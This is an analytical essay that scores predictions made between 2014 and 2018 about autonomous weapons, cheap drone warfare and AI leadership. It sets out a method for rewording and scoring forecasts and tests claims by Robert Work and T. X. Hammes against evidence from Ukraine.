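# Scoring mid-2010s predictions about autonomous weapons and the US-China AI race

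## What was being predicted between 2014 and 2018, and by whom

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Between about 2014 and 2018, defence officials, executives, AI researchers and campaigners publicly predicted how soon such weapons would arrive, how armies would use drones, and when China would lead the world in artificial intelligence. Many of the predictions included a date or a phrase such as "within years, not decades". As of December 2026, most of those deadlines have passed. Armies have fought long wars in Ukraine and Gaza with drones and targeting software, and American and Chinese companies have competed over AI for a decade, which provides a good deal of evidence for judging the predictions.

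### Why the forecasts came when they did

Technical progress partly explains the wave of predictions. Deep learning, in which layered networks of simple adjustable units learn patterns from many examples, had brought fast progress in image and speech recognition since about 2012. Finding a tank in a video frame is an image-recognition problem, so the military relevance was plain. The wider public noticed in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three games to nil in Wuzhen, China. Less than two months later, the Chinese government published a national AI plan with goals running to 2030. But some of the best-known forecasts about weapons date from 2015, before either match, so AlphaGo cannot account for the whole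 wave.

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) told the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that the United States' 25 years without a serious rival were over. He dated the change to China's island-building in the South China Sea, which began in December 2013, and Russia's annexation of Crimea three months later. Both countries were also catching up in guided missiles and bombs. Work said the Pentagon had twice before countered an opponent's strength with new technology and new ways of fighting instead of matching its numbers. It turned to battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and to precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. The "Third Offset" was the search for the next such advantage, which Work expected to find in AI and autonomy.

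The evidence for that expectation was thinner than the confidence of the speech. Members of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, believed AI had reached an inflection point, "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it", as Work put it. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, listed the five building blocks Work had named:

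- autonomous deep-learning systems
- human-machine collaboration
- assisted human operations
- teams of people and machines in combat
- networked semi-autonomous weapons

So the one item on the list that named a type of weapon specified semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a human has selected.

Diplomats took up the subject in the same years. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, civil society groups then urged governments to hold talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. The first meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 in Geneva, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 87 countries there in *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. Two more informal meetings followed in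 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, before states moved to a formal group of governmental experts. The talks created a steady demand for forecasts, because a delegate deciding whether to ban a weapon in advance wants to know how far off it is.

### The open letter of July 2015

One of the best-known forecasts of the period appeared in an open letter about autonomous weapons. A group of AI and robotics researchers released it on 28 July 2015, between the second and third Geneva meetings, at the opening of a large international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosts the text online as the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) and helps to verify signatures.

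The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, 21 of its staff, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). It also lists Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, whose names drew the press. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures.

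The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" leaves room for the automatic guns and missiles that protect ships and bases, and the signatories also excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. They had in mind something more like an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. They did not define "meaningful human control". To support the ban, they forecast that such weapons would be feasible within years, and that the weapons would become cheap, spread widely and set off an arms race.

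### What the terms mean

Three years earlier, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, had defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. "Engage" here means attack. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon halfway between a drone and a missile. Its crew launches it towards an area without knowing which radar it will attack. The Harpy then flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that matches its criteria.

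A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a human has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Homing missiles and torpedoes are examples. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace them to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

The Harpy is autonomous on the usual definitions because it can stay in the air long enough for its crew to launch it without a target in mind. Its software need not be cleverer than a homing missile's. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the American HARM, a missile that also destroys radars. The HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless someone fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres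 at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for one.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, as when the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft decides to fire. It has a human on the loop if a person supervises and can stop an attack. The American Patriot air-defence system has a supervised mode because incoming missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that at that speed the operator may be too late to prevent a mistaken shot and able only to stop further ones. The Pentagon's definition counts these supervised weapons as autonomous.

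An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through a live video feed, often with explosives on board. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid FPV quadcopters in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack bomber bases. An FPV drone has a human in the loop as long as the pilot keeps the video link and chooses the target.

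A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to people who make the formal decision. Fighter pilots have used a simple version for decades. In long-range air combat, a computer identifies a possible enemy aircraft, mostly from radar data, and the pilot decides whether to fire without seeing the aircraft or even a picture of it. The Pentagon treats cueing targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function, provided a human still selects what to attack. Software can therefore handle most of the steps before a strike without the weapon counting as autonomous.

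### Some autonomous weapons already existed

Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapons that people were predicting in 2015 were already in service. Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries that operated or were developing defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode. Weapons that ran without supervision were rarer. Scharre (2018) listed the Harpy, which Israel had sold to India, Turkey, South Korea and China, and an American anti-ship missile from the 1980s. Russia and China also had a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

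Yet Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "do not yet exist", though its definition is nearly the same as the Pentagon's. Scharre and Horowitz tried to reconcile the two views. They assumed that autonomous weapons, whatever the term means, mostly lie in the future, and concluded that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons must be wrong. This is somewhat reasonable, since the public alarm was not about the Patriot. But their approach decides by definition whether autonomous weapons exist yet, and they still had to admit the Harpy and the sea mine as exceptions.

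Other definitions are much stricter. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* quotes a 2011 British definition under which an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent and direction", which comes close to requiring general machine intelligence.

If someone had forecast in 2015 that autonomous weapons would exist by 2020, the forecast would deserve little credit under the Pentagon's definition, which existing weapons already met, and it would be false under the British definition. Battlefield evidence could prove the forecast right or wrong only under a definition in between, such as a mobile weapon that hunts vehicles or people on its own.

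The wording of the Pentagon's definitions also causes confusion. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what a human has selected. Read literally, a drone with target-selection software that its crew never switches on fits both definitions. Heather Roff, a researcher who had addressed the Geneva talks, told the Future of Life Institute that even "select" was unclear and might mean no more than "detect". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the directive still leaves unclear how tightly a human must specify a group of targets. For example, if a swarm is sent to attack a tank formation and the tanks scatter, it is unclear whether the swarm may attack them one by one. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update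 the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Possible, used, and ahead

Forecasters at the time tended not to separate three questions that need different evidence: what would be technically possible, what armies would choose to use, and which country would lead.

General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, distinguished between whether the military could build autonomous weapons and whether it would use them. Garamone's *Vice Chairman* reports his remarks at the Brookings Institution in January 2016. Selva said the military could already build autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea, but the open question was "whether we are willing" to let them attack. The history of the technology supports this distinction, because the ability to build such weapons did not always lead to lasting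 use. The United States had an anti-ship missile in the 1980s that searched for its own targets, but withdrew it in the 1990s. It also developed two other self-targeting weapons, one against tanks and one against radars, but deployed neither.

The open letter moves within a few lines from whether autonomous weapons are feasible to what would follow if any major power pushed ahead with them, which is a claim about how governments behave. Work similarly moved from an inflection point in AI, to the advantage of adopting it early, to the news that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy". Each step may be right, but a working prototype is evidence only of feasibility. AI leadership also involves much more than weapons. China owned Harpys and had reportedly copied them by 2014, but that is very little evidence about whether Chinese companies would build the best AI models.

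### What the forecasters stood to gain

Pentagon officials needed money for a new programme, the Third Offset, so they stood to gain from forecasts in which the technology was close and rivals were moving fast. The budget proposal for 2017 included $18 billion for the programme over five years, with $3 billion of that for teaming people with machines. Sadler, a serving navy captain, argued that the sum was manageable and that resources "must grow". Work said that Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, had "recently" suggested that a fully robotic unit might be possible in the near future. Sadler traces that remark in the notes to an article from February 2013, almost three years before Work's speech.

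Campaigners wanted a pre-emptive ban, which works best when a weapon is near enough to be urgent but not yet in anyone's arsenal. That gave them a reason to predict that the weapons would arrive soon and to hold that they did not exist yet. The researchers who signed the letter also had a professional stake, which they openly acknowledged. They feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash.

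Some predictions came from banks and companies that had investment to attract. Bank of America Merrill Lynch predicted that smart machines would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent, and advised businesses to adopt them early. Work cited the figure to argue that the same logic applied "directly to the military competition", and Sadler repeated it ten months later in a military journal. A forecast written for the bank's business readers thus became part of the case for a weapons budget. Neither man explained how the bank had arrived at the figure.

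Scholars had less at stake in any particular date and were the most willing to leave a question open. Horowitz (2016) judged that simple autonomous weapons were already possible but saw "vast uncertainty" about what AI would do for armies beyond that. Forecasts hedged this heavily are rarely wrong, but they also contain less to score.

The groups overlapped. Hassabis signed the letter while running one of the leading AI companies. Work had headed CNAS before joining the Pentagon's leadership. Scharre, who worked at CNAS in 2015, had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office in charge of revising the directive.

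## How to turn a public statement into a claim that can be scored

Few of the officials, campaigners and bankers who made predictions between 2014 and 2018 worded them so that they could later be marked right or wrong, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks did. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050. He tried to define his terms tightly because he expected people to insist later that a predicted event had already happened.

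The definition of a driverless taxi still became less clear. In 2018 it meant a car that drove itself. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counted them anyway, which made his prediction easier to prove wrong. He had predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 big US cities no earlier than 2028. He marked himself right about 18 months early because he did not believe Waymo could expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027.

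Brooks scores his own predictions, and the form "no earlier than" favours a sceptic because the prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to score them as "not wrong". His 2018 post says the first driverless taxi service would come no earlier than 2022, but the list he reprinted in 2026 says 2021, which is a good reason to check the original.

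A claim is a forecast reworded so that evidence can show it right or wrong, with the original words kept beside it. If the forecaster did not write one at the time, a scorer has to write it years later.

### From quotation to claim

The best source for a claim is the fullest record of what the person said, ideally a recording or a transcript, read with the passages on either side. Short quotations lose their context, and Eric Schmidt's much-quoted lines about China and AI, for example, have been misread. Second-hand dates are unreliable too. The Gerasimov remark that Work called "recent" was almost three years old, and a deadline counted from the wrong date is off by the same amount. Transcripts also contain mistakes. The transcript of Work's speech at one point has "the end-of-war period" for what must have been "the inter-war period".

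The next step is to decide whether the statement is a forecast, a warning, a goal or an exhortation. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless somebody acts, so it was not wrong if governments acted and the danger passed. A goal is what an organisation intends to do, and an exhortation is what the speaker thinks people ought to do. Scorers who treat all four alike will mark campaigners down for succeeding and credit officials with foresight for carrying out their own plans. The fair course is to score only what the speaker asserted would happen, and to score a warning only if nobody acted to prevent the danger.

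The next step is to reword the statement, and the main danger is changing how confident the forecaster sounded. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. When a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be available. This made the statements comparable, but it made some writers sound much more certain than they had been. Michael O'Hanlon, for example, had discussed his uncertainties at length, and Kott and Perconti declined to rank the forecasters partly for this reason.

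*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) excluded forecasts that relied on words like "perhaps". That seems the better rule for statements with "may" or "perhaps", because no outcome can contradict them. But someone who says that a weapon "could" exist in ten years is forecasting feasibility, which evidence can settle.

Vague words need a threshold. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. When every reasonable threshold gives the same answer, the scorer can pick any of them.

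A forecast may also describe something that already exists. Mullins found that a 1964 panel had predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Her researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast. Mid-2010s forecasts of autonomous weapons raise the same problem because the Harpy already existed. The remedy is to define the terms narrowly enough that the claim was false when the forecaster made it. If the wording does not allow that, the claim cannot be scored.

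### Deadlines, tests and evidence

Some forecasters gave a year, and then the deadline is the end of that year. "In ten years" means ten years from the date of the statement. Other phrases need a rule:

- "Within years, not decades" gets ten years, so a statement from July 2015 was due in July 2025.
- "Soon" and "in the near future" get five years.
- A forecast with no date gets ten years.

These rules are somewhat arbitrary, and another scorer might reasonably allow 15 years for the first, but scorers must fix their rules before looking at the evidence. A forecast with no deadline can never fail. A scorer can mark a claim true before its deadline but should wait until the deadline has passed to mark it false.

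*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, early or late. Mullins, a co-author, used the same rule in her own study. If someone predicted in 1990 that a thing would happen in 2000, the horizon was ten years and the event had to fall between 1997 and 2003. This rule is a good way to measure timing, but it is less suitable for warnings about weapons, because a weapon that arrives four years early makes the warning more urgent without making it less accurate.

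The scorer must also choose which of three tests a technology forecast has to meet by the deadline. Readiness means a working system exists, adoption means people use it in large numbers, and effect means it changes outcomes in the way the forecaster predicted. The gaps between them can be very long. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a talk in 1987 about a self-driving vehicle on a motorway near Munich. Almost four decades later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city. Brooks thinks that reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale, and that people make bad predictions because they jump from one time scale to another.

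Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on readiness, giving full marks if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, had one on sale, or was using one even experimentally. They argued that adoption and effect are often invisible in peacetime, and that the outbreak of a war is separate from the progress of a technology. The war in Ukraine has partly removed that difficulty, so scorers can choose the test from the forecaster's wording, using readiness for "feasible", adoption for "everywhere" and effect for "decisive". If the wording fits two tests, it is best to score both. A forecast that a country will lead in AI needs a named measure instead, because a country can publish the most papers while its best models trail another country's.

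Before searching for evidence, the scorer should write down what would count for and against the claim. Otherwise the scorer may accept the first supporting example, such as a single video of a robot, and stop looking. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Muehlhauser mentions a forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The sources that Mullins's team found had figures for other years but not for 2000, so someone had to guess. Her team could check only 57 percent of the 761 forecasts that had looked checkable. Forecasts about weapons pose a further problem because manufacturers and governments at war supply many of the figures.

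### The scale and the second scorer

Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, on the grounds that a technology can arrive in a somewhat different form from the one predicted. The scale for the forecasts of 2014 to 2018 is close to theirs:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole claim was true by the deadline |
| 0.75 | True apart from a minor part or a small shortfall |
| 0.5 | About half true |
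| 0.25 | Only a minor part was true |
| 0 | False |
| Not yet due | The deadline falls after early December 2026 and the claim has not yet come true |
| Cannot be scored | Not a forecast, too vague, already true when made, or no usable evidence |

A scorer should give 0.5 only when they can say which half of the claim came true. When the evidence is confusing, they may be tempted to give partial credit, but they should mark the claim "cannot be scored".

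A second person should then score the same claim without seeing the first result. Kott and Perconti used ten experts, at least four of whom scored each statement. For the statement that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout, seven experts gave full marks, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0.3. They presumably disagreed about what a scout must do. Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to the experts who knew the field best. But all ten experts were civilian employees of the US Army, and people from one institution may agree because they share its assumptions. Where there is no second scorer, printing the claim, deadline and evidence next to the score lets readers score the claim themselves.

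### Why two studies got such different results

Kott and Perconti's 81 statements had a mean score of 0.76. Fye and colleagues found that only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful. Taken at face value, the first result makes long-range forecasting look far more reliable than the second does.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a success. For example, a forecast made in 1996 that a certain drone would exist in 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so under the 30 percent rule the drone has to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If a company put it on sale in 2005, the forecast fails under that rule but gets full marks from Kott and Perconti. They also didn't require anyone to adopt the technology. Partial credit explains little of the gap, because they scored 71 of the 81 statements as either 0 or 1.

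The forecasts also differed. Kott and Perconti looked at forecasts with horizons of 20 years or more, which they say Fye and colleagues had removed as outliers. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess. Some of the remaining forecasts were easy, such as that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Muehlhauser points out that studies of this kind rarely have a baseline, such as what an ordinary educated person would have said at the time. Without one, it is hard to know how much skill a score of 0.76 required.

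The 14 percent is not very stable either. When Mullins applied the 30 percent rule to a new set of long-range forecasts, she found success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Her set included forecasts about population and the economy, but the rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 percent. So there is no single success rate to compare with the forecasts of 2014 to 2018. A score from a readiness test should not be compared with one from a test of timing or adoption.

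In Kott and Perconti's results, statements about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported a similar pattern when a panel rated 100 forecasts from 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright attributed this to computing's steady trends of falling cost and rising capability, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. Armed drones belong to both groups, since their cameras and chips follow such trends but their batteries and explosives may not.

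None of these studies counts important developments that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti regard as a profound limitation of their own work. For example, Brooks correctly predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he admits that he had no idea it would be large language models.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

If forecasters give probabilities, there is a better measure than partial credit. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

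B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 90, 60 and 30 percent, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.15. Someone who said 50 percent every time would get 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming to be certain that it will happen worsens the expected score to 0.30, because there is a 30 percent chance of the maximum penalty.

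Almost nobody who made public forecasts about autonomous weapons or the AI race gave a probability. Muehlhauser found the same in the long-range forecasting exercises he had seen, and noted that people use words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence. A scorer could turn "likely" into 70 percent, but the result would partly measure the scorer's own guess. A scorer could also treat every flat statement as a probability of 100 percent, but the Brier score would then equal the share of forecasts that were false, so calculating it would add no information.

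### Six ways of reasoning

The last step is to tag each claim with the kind of reasoning behind it, in order to see later which kinds did better. Six tags cover most of the forecasts from the period:

- Cost-trend reasoning starts from the falling price and rising performance of parts already on sale.
- Bottleneck reasoning starts from the scarcest thing needed, such as advanced chips or a reliable radio link.
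- Input counting adds up data, papers, engineers or money to predict who will lead.
- Target repeating presents a government's or company's stated goal as a forecast.
- Incentive reasoning asks what armies, companies or states would gain or lose by acting.
- Historical analogy relies on likeness to an earlier case, such as gunpowder, Sputnik or the Kalashnikov rifle.

Many speakers used more than one argument, so the tag should reflect the one their forecast relied on most, based on the forecaster's own words. A scorer who knows that a forecast failed may judge its reasoning too harshly, so ideally someone who has not seen the scores should assign the tags.

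Comparisons between methods can also mislead. Mullins found that 48 percent of forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded, against 16 percent of those from expert opinion. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so its authors and questions may explain the low figure. Which method does better also depends on what the study measures. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

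### A worked example: the first thing through the breach

After Work's speech at CNAS in December 2015, the think tank's Shawn Brimley asked him how soldiers would cover the last hundred yards to an enemy armed with guided weapons. Work admitted that the Pentagon had not studied this enough. He then said it would be "shame on us" if, ten years on, "the first thing going through the door of a breach" was not an unmanned system. A breach is an opening that attackers force through obstacles or into a building. Work said the same about a future without "more unmanned systems than U.S. Army and Marine Corps ground units".

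Work was urging his own department to achieve something, and he had some power over whether it did. His "us" was the American military, and both the question and the rest of his answer concerned American soldiers and marines. The remark's only forecast is the implied one that the goal would be possible by then, since it makes no sense to shame people for failing at the impossible. Still, the line is easily quoted as a prediction, so it is useful to see how it would score as one. The deadline would be 14 December 2025, but Work introduced the line with "you probably heard me say", so an earlier version may exist with an earlier deadline.

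The statement scores 0 as a forecast of what US ground forces would normally do. The US Army fought no major assault on a defended line in those ten years, so the evidence has to come from its equipment and training. The Army experimented with remote-controlled breaching vehicles, but crewed vehicles remained the standard. Army planners wanted machines to go first on the most dangerous approaches, but as a long-term goal.

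The answer is different for Ukraine. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the first capture of an enemy position without any infantry. He said the Russians surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. He was speaking to defence industry workers, whom he had reason to encourage, and the announcement came after Work's deadline. But the article also cites a report by the think tank CSIS on a comparable operation near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. Soldiers steered the ground robots there by remote control. The robots still count because Work said "unmanned", not "autonomous", and in the same speech he wanted only humans to decide when to use lethal force.

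If the claim is that some army would be able to lead an assault with unmanned systems, it came true a year before the deadline and scores 1. The words "lead an assault" matter because soldiers were already sending small robots into caves and buildings before 2015.

By the December 2025 deadline, an army was doing this, but not yet routinely, so the claim scores 0.25. In Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), Davyd Aloian, a senior Ukrainian security official, said in May 2026 that troops began developing such attacks "more than a year ago" and that "right now, we're massively starting to implement this." Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but that total is weak evidence about assaults, because the robots also carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Under the 30 percent rule, the window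 would stay open until December 2028, and the claim might well succeed.

The second half of the remark is harder to interpret, and it can't be scored under either of two readings. If "units" means battalions, the claim was already true when Work made it, because US ground forces owned thousands of small drones and bomb-disposal robots. Perhaps he said "in" and the transcriber heard "than", in which case he only wanted more unmanned systems in ground units and didn't say how many more.

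The best tag is target repeating, because quoting the remark as a forecast presents an official's goal for his own department as a prediction. A second scorer could argue for incentive reasoning, since guided weapons give armies a strong reason to send a machine first. In a comparison of forecasters, only the first row of the table should count. The other rows show how the score would change if a scorer treated the remark as a forecast.

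| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, December 2015 | US ground forces ought to send an unmanned system through a breach first | December 2025 | Cannot be scored (exhortation) | Target repeating |
| Same remark, read as a forecast | US ground forces will routinely do so (adoption) | December 2025 | 0 | Target repeating |
| Same remark, any army | Some army will routinely do so (adoption) | December 2025 | 0.25 | Target repeating |
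| Same remark, any army | Some army will be able to lead an assault with unmanned systems (readiness) | December 2025 | 1 | Target repeating |
| Work, December 2015 | Unmanned systems will outnumber US Army and Marine Corps ground units | December 2025 | Cannot be scored (already true or too vague) | Target repeating |

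## Forecasts that small, cheap drones would dominate the battlefield

Work's remark about the breach is hard to score because he did not mean it as a forecast, but the people who predicted a future of cheap drones did intend to forecast, and they supported their predictions with prices. In *The Future of Warfare*, Hammes (2014), a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University, wrote that within the decade American forces should expect attacks by cheap drones "on every combat deployment". He wanted the Pentagon to buy fewer of its superb but very expensive aircraft and ships and to add large numbers of small, smart and cheap weapons.

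### The cost argument

The argument starts from the rising price of conventional weapons. The US Air Force planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters but stopped at 187 because of their cost. *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) described the same trend across the Navy and Air Force, whose budgets grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2008, not counting war costs, while the number of ships fell by 10 percent and aircraft by 20 percent.

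Drones were getting cheaper because they could use chips, cameras and satellite navigation developed for phones and hobbyists. In 2014 Hammes cited a British prototype of a printed drone that would cost about $9. He repeated the figure in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (Hammes 2016) but specified that it covered only the drone's body. A more realistic example was a $2,500 drone that researchers at the University of Virginia could print in a day and steer with an Android phone.

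The technology journalist David Hambling gave similar prices in his book *Swarm Troopers* (2015). One of his examples, mentioned in Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2017), was the Razor, a $2,000 drone that the research organisation MITRE built from printed parts and phone technology. The publisher's blurb, in Tattered Cover's *Swarm Troopers* (2015) listing, promised drones for $1,000 each.

Hammes argued that cheap drones could do serious damage even though they cannot carry much. Hobby quadcopters could already carry a three-ounce camera for half an hour, and he thought three ounces of explosive would be enough to pierce the thin skin of an aircraft. If the target is full of fuel or ammunition, the drone only needs to set that off. He suggested attacking armour with a small charge that turns a copper plate into a projectile. Insurgents in Iraq had used such charges against American vehicles.

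Hammes then compared drones with artillery. In 2015, a fuze that makes an ordinary 155-millimetre shell accurate cost about $10,000. He predicted that commercial drones would cost much less than the fuze, reach further than artillery, and need far less training and supply.

The attacker cares about the cost of a hit more than the price of a drone:

cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ share of drones that hit

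At $2,500 a drone, a hit costs $25,000 even if only one drone in ten gets through, which is little to pay for hitting a tank or a bomber. The defender has to stop nearly all of them. Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, pointed out that missile batteries run out, a gun can only point in one direction at a time, and even a laser needs several seconds per target. If each interceptor costs more than the weapon it stops, the attacker can buy more weapons. Scharre still wanted armies to field a mix that included some expensive systems.

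Finally, Hammes calculated that a factory with 100 printers could make 10,000 drones a day, or 100 per printer. The Virginia drone took a day to print, so his calculation relied on a new process that was about a hundred times faster.

Hammes also used a historical analogy. Between the world wars the US Navy built 18 battleships and only eight aircraft carriers, but by 1941 carriers dominated naval battles. He counted carrier aircraft as the small and numerous weapons of the day. But those aircraft needed a very large ship to carry them to battle, so the analogy is better evidence for investing in new technology than in cheap technology.

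### Different people meant different drones

Hammes mostly had in mind drones that fly themselves to an area and look for a target. Scharre was more interested in swarms, which he defined as drones that coordinate with each other and adapt as they go, so "a deluge is not a swarm". In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre 2014), he predicted that militaries that worked out how to use swarms would have a significant advantage. He also thought that armies with many drones could not afford the staff to control each one remotely.

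Hambling predicted large numbers of cheap drones and software that would let one operator control many of them. He thought a swarm could act as a "flying minefield" and neutralise an infantry battalion or even an aircraft carrier.

Vladimir Putin made the strongest forecast, telling schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that drones would fight future wars. According to The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, he said that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender".

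The best-known sceptics, the political scientists Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, argued in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. They were writing about much more expensive drones, "current-generation" armed models such as the American Predator and Reaper, which fly low and slowly and had mostly been used against militants without serious air defences. The Hoover Institution puts the price of a Reaper at about $30 million, which is half that of a fighter jet but enough to buy 12,000 of Hammes's $2,500 drones.

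The two sides disagreed less than it seems. A shorter article by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), warned against confusing the drones of the day with those of the future, and named swarms, stealth and speed as developments that could change its conclusion. It came close to describing the FPV drone when it said that militant groups could use a small drone with explosives attached as a precision weapon, but it did not suggest that large armies would want millions of them.

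Another reason for doubt was research, reported by Lawfare, that found drones needed far more supporting infrastructure than most commentators imagined. The analyst Shmuel Shmuel also argued, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018), that the computing power behind robotic vehicles would improve old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns too, which could then shoot down swarms at a reasonable cost.

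### What the figures from Ukraine count

Ukraine provides the best test of the cost argument. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones, roughly 900 times as many. That is about 12,000 a day, slightly more than the output of Hammes's hypothetical factory. But Ukraine reached this output with hundreds of manufacturers and a heavy reliance on Chinese parts, rather than with a single factory full of 3D printers.

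The production figure probably overstates how many drones reached the front. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year. Stockpiles could explain part of the gap, and some manufacturers may have counted what they could make rather than what they delivered. Even the lower figure is easily high enough to count as adoption.

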